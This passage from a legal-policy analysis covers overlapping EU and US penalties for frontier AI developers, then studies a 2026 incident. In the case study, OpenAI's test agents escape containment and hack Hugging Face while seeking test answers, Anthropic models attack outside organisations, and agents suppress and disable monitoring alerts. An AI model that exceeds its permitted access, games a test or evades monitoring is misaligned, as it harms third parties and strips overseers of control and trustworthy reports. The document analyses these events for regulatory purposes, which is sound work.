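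This wording does not appear to cover fines on model developers. Article 101 separately lists the factors the Commission must weigh, and earlier fines are not among them. When the facts are identical, the Commission must still take an earlier European fine into account, because *bpost* requires the total to be proportionate. When the facts are merely related, the developer can only make a general argument under Article 101 that the fine is disproportionate.

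EU legislators have barred regulators from imposing a cybersecurity fine after a data protection fine for the same conduct, but the AI Act contains no similar bar on fines involving AI models.

When a developer builds an agent on its own model, the AI Office now supervises both. If the Commission fined the developer for the model, closed the case and then opened another about the agent, it would struggle to show that two parts of the same Act had different aims. Dealing with both in one decision would be safer, because *ne bis in idem* forbids a second set of proceedings but not several findings in the first.

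### How finely an authority can divide the facts

No European court has yet applied the test to an AI Act fine, and the phrase "linked together in time and space" is open to interpretation. The Commission could describe its case as a failure to evaluate a model in March, while a data protection authority describes its own as the theft of records in June. The developer would argue that this was one continuous failure, because the evaluation it skipped in March would have prevented the theft in June.

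Authorities can also divide the facts by country. Dobosz, in *The Housekeeping of the Court of Justice*, values *Nordzucker* partly for clarifying how territorial effects bear on whether two cases concern the same facts. If an AI developer makes a false safety claim in every member state, each national consumer authority might fine it for misleading that country's residents. According to eucrim's *CJEU Clarified Duplication of Punitive Administrative Proceedings in Competition Law*, the national court must examine all the relevant circumstances to decide what the earlier decision covered. Other authorities can therefore punish more of the conduct if the first one described its case narrowly.

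### Separate punishments in the United States

The American Constitution also forbids punishing anyone twice for the same offence, but the ban generally doesn't cover penalties that a legislature meant to be civil. In *Hudson v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court let prosecutors charge bankers whom a regulator had already fined for the same conduct. The penalties in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are all civil. European judges more readily treat a penalty as criminal even when the law calls it something else.

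The ban also doesn't stop separate governments from each punishing the same act. In *Heath v. Alabama* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed Alabama to convict a man of murder after Georgia had convicted him of the same killing. In *Gamble v. United States* (2019), it confirmed that a state and the federal government may both prosecute the same conduct. California, New York and Illinois could therefore each punish the hospital developer, even if their penalties were criminal.

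The Excessive Fines Clause of the US Constitution forbids fines that are grossly disproportionate to the offence. The Supreme Court first struck down a penalty under the clause in *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), where the government wanted to keep all of the $357,144 that a traveller had failed to declare. The Court has never settled whether the clause protects companies. Judges also usually compare one fine with one offence instead of adding up the fines that several governments have imposed. A $1 million fine for a violation that killed 60 people would easily be allowed. The clause would matter more if a prosecutor counted each of ten million readers of a false safety claim as a separate violation and asked for $25 billion.

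The Due Process Clause generally limits punitive damages to roughly nine times the compensation. The Supreme Court also held in *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007) that a jury may not punish a company for harm to people outside the lawsuit. If the 60 families sued separately, each jury could punish the developer only for the death in its own case, although it could consider the danger to others when judging how badly the developer had behaved. This prevents 60 juries from each punishing the developer for all 60 deaths, but it doesn't require them to deduct what California or the EU has already collected.

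Federal prosecutors have a policy against "piling on". Since 2018 the Justice Department has told its lawyers to coordinate with one another, and to consider what other federal, state and foreign authorities are collecting for the same misconduct. When the French bank Société Générale settled a bribery case that year, the department credited a payment in France against half of the bank's $585 million criminal penalty. But companies can't enforce the policy in court, and prosecutors may still seek more if the misconduct is grave or the company was slow to cooperate. The policy does not bind state attorneys general, who enforce the existing AI laws.

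### Between Brussels and California

*Ne bis in idem* wouldn't protect a developer from an EU fine if it had already paid a penalty in California, because Article 50 of the EU Charter covers only acquittals and convictions "within the Union". Showa Denko, a Japanese maker of graphite electrodes, had paid fines outside Europe for a worldwide cartel and asked the Commission to take them into account. In 2006 the Court of Justice ruled that the Commission didn't have to. American law has no general rule that a European fine reduces a state penalty.

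At present, this gap affects relatively little money. If the three states collected $17 million from Anthropic and the Commission deducted it from the maximum European fine of $138 million, the fine would fall by about an eighth. The deduction could be much larger if an American jury awarded punitive damages or Congress passed one of the bills with daily penalties.

### Federal preemption

Congress can override state law, a power known as preemption. In 2025 it considered but dropped a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, as CSIS recounts. The Trump administration then tried to override state AI laws without a new statute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the main steps. A December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" ones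 ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the FTC sought comments on a proposed statement that federal law implicitly overrides laws like Colorado's AI Act where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to cancel state laws.

The pressure may still have influenced Colorado, which replaced its AI Act with a weaker law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on the lawsuits that the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI had brought against the original. Other states kept legislating, and as of early December 2026 no federal statute overrides the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois.

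The leading bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning independent audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. "New" could mean any duty beyond the federal ones or only duties that states adopt later. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office suggests the broader meaning, because it names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets.

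The bill would replace these laws and set much larger penalties. A developer that breached a duty for a whole year could owe up to $365 million, at $1 million a day. In the running example, the developer would then buy the precaution if the chance of a penalty were above 55%. The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and disobeying a suspension would carry fines of up to $10 million a day.

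The bill would remove the state regimes, but not necessarily the states' role as enforcers. State Attorneys General could opt in to receive audit and incident reports, and could sue for the federal penalties. Generally applicable law would survive, so the hospital families could still bring tort claims. The bill would also cover some developers that the states exempt, because its main threshold is $50 million of revenue and $1 billion of spending on AI development over three years, while the states require more than $500 million of annual revenue.

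Other proposals go further. The FRONTIER Act grew from a draft called the Great American AI Act, which would override state laws for three years. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls that draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed but thinks its sweeping override would make it do more harm than good. A Senate draft reported in September would also override state laws, while imposing a duty of care on AI companies and letting the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

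None of these proposals is close to becoming law. By mid-September, no AI bill that had cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The FRONTIER Act was still in committee that month. Democrats will control both chambers from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks the election could bring a federal standard but won't end the patchwork of state laws. On 19 November Trahan proposed "floor preemption", which would keep state laws that protect the public more than the federal act and override the rest. Somebody would have to decide which state laws are more protective. New York's law, for example, has a strict 72-hour reporting deadline but penalties far below the federal ones.

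Supporters and opponents of federal preemption debated in Washington on 1 December. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, wants one national standard because conflicting state rules are costly, especially for small businesses. For instance, some laws require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data needed to do so. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, replied that states are testing approaches that Congress can build on, and objected to a three-year override because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Alan Butler of EPIC wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve direct conflicts.

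Schruers's argument is weaker for frontier safety than for AI law in general. Its example comes from online safety rules, whereas the three frontier laws are nearly alike and exempt small businesses from their penalties. Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, so the two sides are closer on these laws than on children's safety or fraud. Losing the states' fines would matter little if a federal penalty of $1 million a day replaced them. Losing the states' power to add duties could matter more. Illinois required audits before Congress did, and a state that discovered a better safeguard could no longer require it if it fell within the three areas.

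## What the 2026 Hugging Face case shows so far

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. Nobody was hurt, but state, federal and European authorities began asking questions. The break-in is an early test of how several legal regimes respond to the same failure at a frontier developer. As of early December 2026, none of these authorities had imposed a penalty.

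### The break-in

OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, and had reduced their safeguards for the test. AI agents running on these models searched online for the test answers and spent a weekend inside Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the damage to an internal research model. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, played a smaller part.

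Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with the models the company hosts for the public. Hugging Face told law enforcement, although it did not yet know who was responsible. OpenAI says its monitoring raised an alert on 19 July and that its staff connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

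OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. One of its teams saw agents reaching the internet without permission in late May, more than seven weeks before the alert. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage, and the security team closed some of the gaps. But the leaders handling the outage did not understand what the other team had seen, and the tests resumed.

Anthropic disclosed similar failures soon afterward. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that Anthropic's models had reached the internet during tests and attacked three outside organizations. By 9 September, Anthropic had disclosed four such incidents. Its review, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), found that a configuration mistake had connected the tests to the internet, but also that the models had recklessly discounted evidence that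 their targets were real.

### How the authorities responded

State officials acted first. On 3 August, 13 days after OpenAI's announcement, the Iowa Attorney General and 14 others wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They told the company to preserve its records and to stop testing its models on advanced cyberattacks until it could show the tests were under control. They also suggested that it might have broken consumer protection and privacy laws. The letter was not legally binding. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced that the state had issued a subpoena, a legally enforceable demand for evidence, that same month.

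California was not among the 15 states. It announced its own investigation in September, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued OpenAI on 16 November, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

The FTC opened an inquiry over the summer. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the FTC confirmed in October that it had sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations. The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

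The European Commission's AI Office sent both companies requests for information about the incidents. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings, which could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies, Stanciuc reports.

LASST, a public interest law group, filed the first private lawsuit on 29 September, according to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026). *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LASST wants a court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking anyone else, and that OpenAI says the suit is without merit.

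Hugging Face does not appear to have sued. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said the company believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face instead asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power and the agents' records, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. This is a problem for Weil's proposal to charge developers punitive damages after near misses, which needs a victim willing to sue. Hugging Face is in the same industry as OpenAI and had good reasons to prefer a deal.

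### Why California used a general law

California wrote SB 53 partly to address the danger of AI models escaping their developers' control. But the state concluded that the break-in did not meet the act's threshold for reporting, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

Because nobody was hurt, SB 53 would have required OpenAI to report the break-in only if the model had deceived OpenAI. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count. OpenAI had designed its test to provoke hacking rather than deception, so a prosecutor could have tried to argue that the deception provision applied. But the prosecutor would also have had to show that the episode made a catastrophe materially more likely.

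Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Newsom should have signed SB 1047 instead. SB 1047 would have required developers to report a model acting on its own without a user's request, if this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. OpenAI would have had less room to argue that it didn't need to report the break-in. New York's law uses the same definition as SB 53, so it probably wouldn't require a report of a similar break-in either.

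California's Unfair Competition Law has no such threshold, so Attorney General Rob Bonta can use it although nobody was injured. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control, while it ran models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight and in a flawed environment. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", anticipating the defense that nobody could have predicted what the agents would do. OpenAI's own account of the signals it missed in May and July will help support his claim.

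Bonta also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, an interference with rights that a whole community shares. States have used nuisance law against polluters and makers of lead paint. It appeals to them because a court can order the defendant to remove a continuing danger.

Some of the same facts might have supported SB 53 claims, worth at most $1 million each, that OpenAI departed from its framework or misled the public. The Unfair Competition Law offers a potentially larger total, along with court orders and the return of money. But it sets no standard for containing a dangerous model during a test, so a judge will have to decide what safeguards would have been adequate, and other developers won't know until then.

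OpenAI publicly argues that California has singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Anthropic's incidents lend this some support, since the FTC and the AI Office are questioning both companies but California has sued only OpenAI. However, Bonta's claims cover what OpenAI told the public as well as the escape, and the complaint accuses the company of stonewalling investigators.

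### Whether the AI Act covers a model in testing

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development work on a model before the developer puts it on the market. Constantin reports that lawyers think this exemption puts the summer's tests outside the Commission's authority. Their argument is strongest for the research model that did most of the damage, because OpenAI never intended to release it.

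The Commission could reply that the Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks from developing those models, as well as from selling them. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. But this duty applies only to models the Act covers.

The Commission has a better argument about GPT-5.6 Sol, because customers were already using it. OpenAI says agents running on Sol reproduced part of the attack and copied some private data into a public dataset. OpenAI could answer that the version it was testing had weaker safeguards and wasn't available to customers. But it would be odd if a developer could exempt a model from the Act by turning off its safeguards.

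The exemption also does not cover testing in "real world conditions". The Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, but the agents reached the real world without anyone planning such a trial.

Even if the Act applies, the Commission would have difficulty penalizing the break-in itself, because its power to fine model developers began about three weeks later and EU law generally forbids retroactive penalties. A fine would be legally safer if it punished later conduct, such as a continuing failure to assess the risks of testing or a misleading answer to the AI Office. The Commission has also asked whether the breaches affected any organizations based in the EU. The answer may not be simple, because Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York and an office in Paris.

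The outcome matters beyond this case. Developers often reduce a model's safeguards during testing to find out what it can do, so an escape may be most dangerous then. If the exemption covers such tests, the AI Act's fines give developers no direct reason to contain them. A developer could also avoid the Act's duties for its most capable model by keeping it inside the company.

### What OpenAI could owe

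California is asking for $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. It has named two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, so a violation by both would cost $5,000. The total depends almost entirely on what the court counts:

| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum for both defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control that OpenAI admitted to investigators | 80 | $400,000 |
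| Each agent that took part in the attack | 700 | $3.5 million |
| Each action in Hugging Face's log of the attack | 17,000 | $85 million |
| Each misleading communication, at the number in the Johnson & Johnson case | 240,000 | $1.2 billion |

Counting each agent or action as a violation would be a stretch, because the law punishes business practices and an agent's individual steps are not obviously business practices. Misleading communications are a more natural unit to count, and courts have accepted them before. At half the maximum penalty for each, as in the Johnson & Johnson case, the last figure would be $600 million. But California would have to show that OpenAI made its safety claims that often, or persuade the court to count everyone who read them.

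The other regimes count differently:

| Regime | How it counts | OpenAI's rough exposure |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Up to $1 million per violation | Nothing for failing to report; $2 million if it broke its framework and misled the public |
| Public nuisance | No penalty; the court orders a remedy | The cost of the remedy |
| FTC Act | Usually no fine for a first breach | Nothing at first; about $53,000 for each later breach of an order |
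| EU AI Act | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover | About $390 million, if the Act applies |
| Private claims | Losses that the victim can prove | Unknown; Hugging Face asked for $100 million of computing power |

The AI Act figure is based on press estimates of OpenAI's 2025 revenue, about $13 billion. A decision in 2027 would probably use 2026 revenue, which is likely to be much higher. For Anthropic's incidents, the equivalent maximum fine, based on 2025 revenue, is the $138 million calculated earlier.

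The cost of a nuisance remedy is especially hard to estimate. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court upheld an order that made paint companies pay into a fund for removing lead paint from older homes, and the companies later settled for $305 million. OpenAI's agents left much less to clean up. A court would more likely order OpenAI to change how it tests models, and the main burden would be slower research.

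California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations. The sum could be large if the court decides that safety claims helped sell subscriptions, or almost nothing if it looks only at the tests, which earned no revenue.

### How the violation came to light

The detection probabilities in the earlier table are based on the assumption that somebody always notices a harmful attack and that an authority always learns of it. Both happened here, but they depended on two companies. Hugging Face detected and reported the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI then connected the attack to its own agents and announced this. A smaller victim might not have noticed the attack, and a less forthcoming developer might not have disclosed its involvement.

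OpenAI says it found the activity through its own monitoring and then notified Hugging Face. But the complaint states that, by OpenAI's own account, it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. If an authority were deciding how much to reduce a penalty for self-reporting, the main question would be which version is correct.

Less serious incidents were much harder for outsiders to see. OpenAI admitted to California's investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents, according to Xinhua. Some of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial, but Bonta complains that OpenAI refused to provide the details needed to tell. The total came out because California investigated and had the power to demand answers, even though its frontier law had not required a report.

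Defenders of overlapping regimes expect this to be the main benefit of a second enforcer. The AI Office and the FTC can now read the number in a public complaint and ask about the other incidents. Neither has said whether it is doing so.

The case also illustrates the critics' worry about candor. Bonta uses OpenAI's publications against it, including an October report that its agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Another developer might conclude that it should publish less, but Bonta also attacks OpenAI for what it left out, so publishing less carries risk too. No regime has offered a penalty discount that would clearly make full disclosure cheaper than withholding information.

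### How quickly the regimes moved

California sued 118 days after OpenAI's announcement, which is quick for a case this technical. The cartel cases described earlier took the Commission four to six years. The Commission may open proceedings over the AI incidents within about six months of the first disclosure, but that would only start the process, and the dispute over the research exemption could end up in court.

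Even California's pace is slow for a company whose models improve every few months. OpenAI announced on 26 August that it was preparing to release a more capable model, Astra, and released it before December. Any order a court eventually makes will apply to models quite different from the ones that escaped.

### Limited harm and no penalty

The agents accessed five customer datasets at Hugging Face, and OpenAI says its own customers were unaffected. That loss is too small to test whether liability works when the harm exceeds what a company can pay. The agents were trying to cheat on a test, and nobody has a good way to estimate how often that kind of behavior would lead to a catastrophe, so it is also hard to say how close they came to causing one. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", and the complaint warns of danger to anything connected to the internet.

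Because no penalty has been imposed, the case also gives little indication of how large one would be in practice. California could settle for a modest sum and a promise to improve, and the Commission could close its inquiry without a fine. No court has decided whether a developer is responsible for what its agents do without being told to. California's AB 316 stops OpenAI from blaming the agents' autonomy, but Bonta still has to prove that the company itself broke the law.

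OpenAI has changed how it tests models. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that by 18 August the company had paused some training for two weeks and announced new security protocols. It later described more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more computing power for monitoring. OpenAI took the first of these steps before anyone had sued and before California had announced its investigation, so those cases cannot have prompted them directly. But it may well have expected legal trouble, because 15 attorneys general had already written to it and the Commission's power to fine had just taken effect.

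OpenAI had other reasons to act. Fortune (2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that its handling of the incident was likely to affect the price. The agents had also broken into OpenAI's own research systems, which it would want to protect whatever the law said. OpenAI says that some of the new safeguards were a response to Astra's abilities, separately from the break-in.
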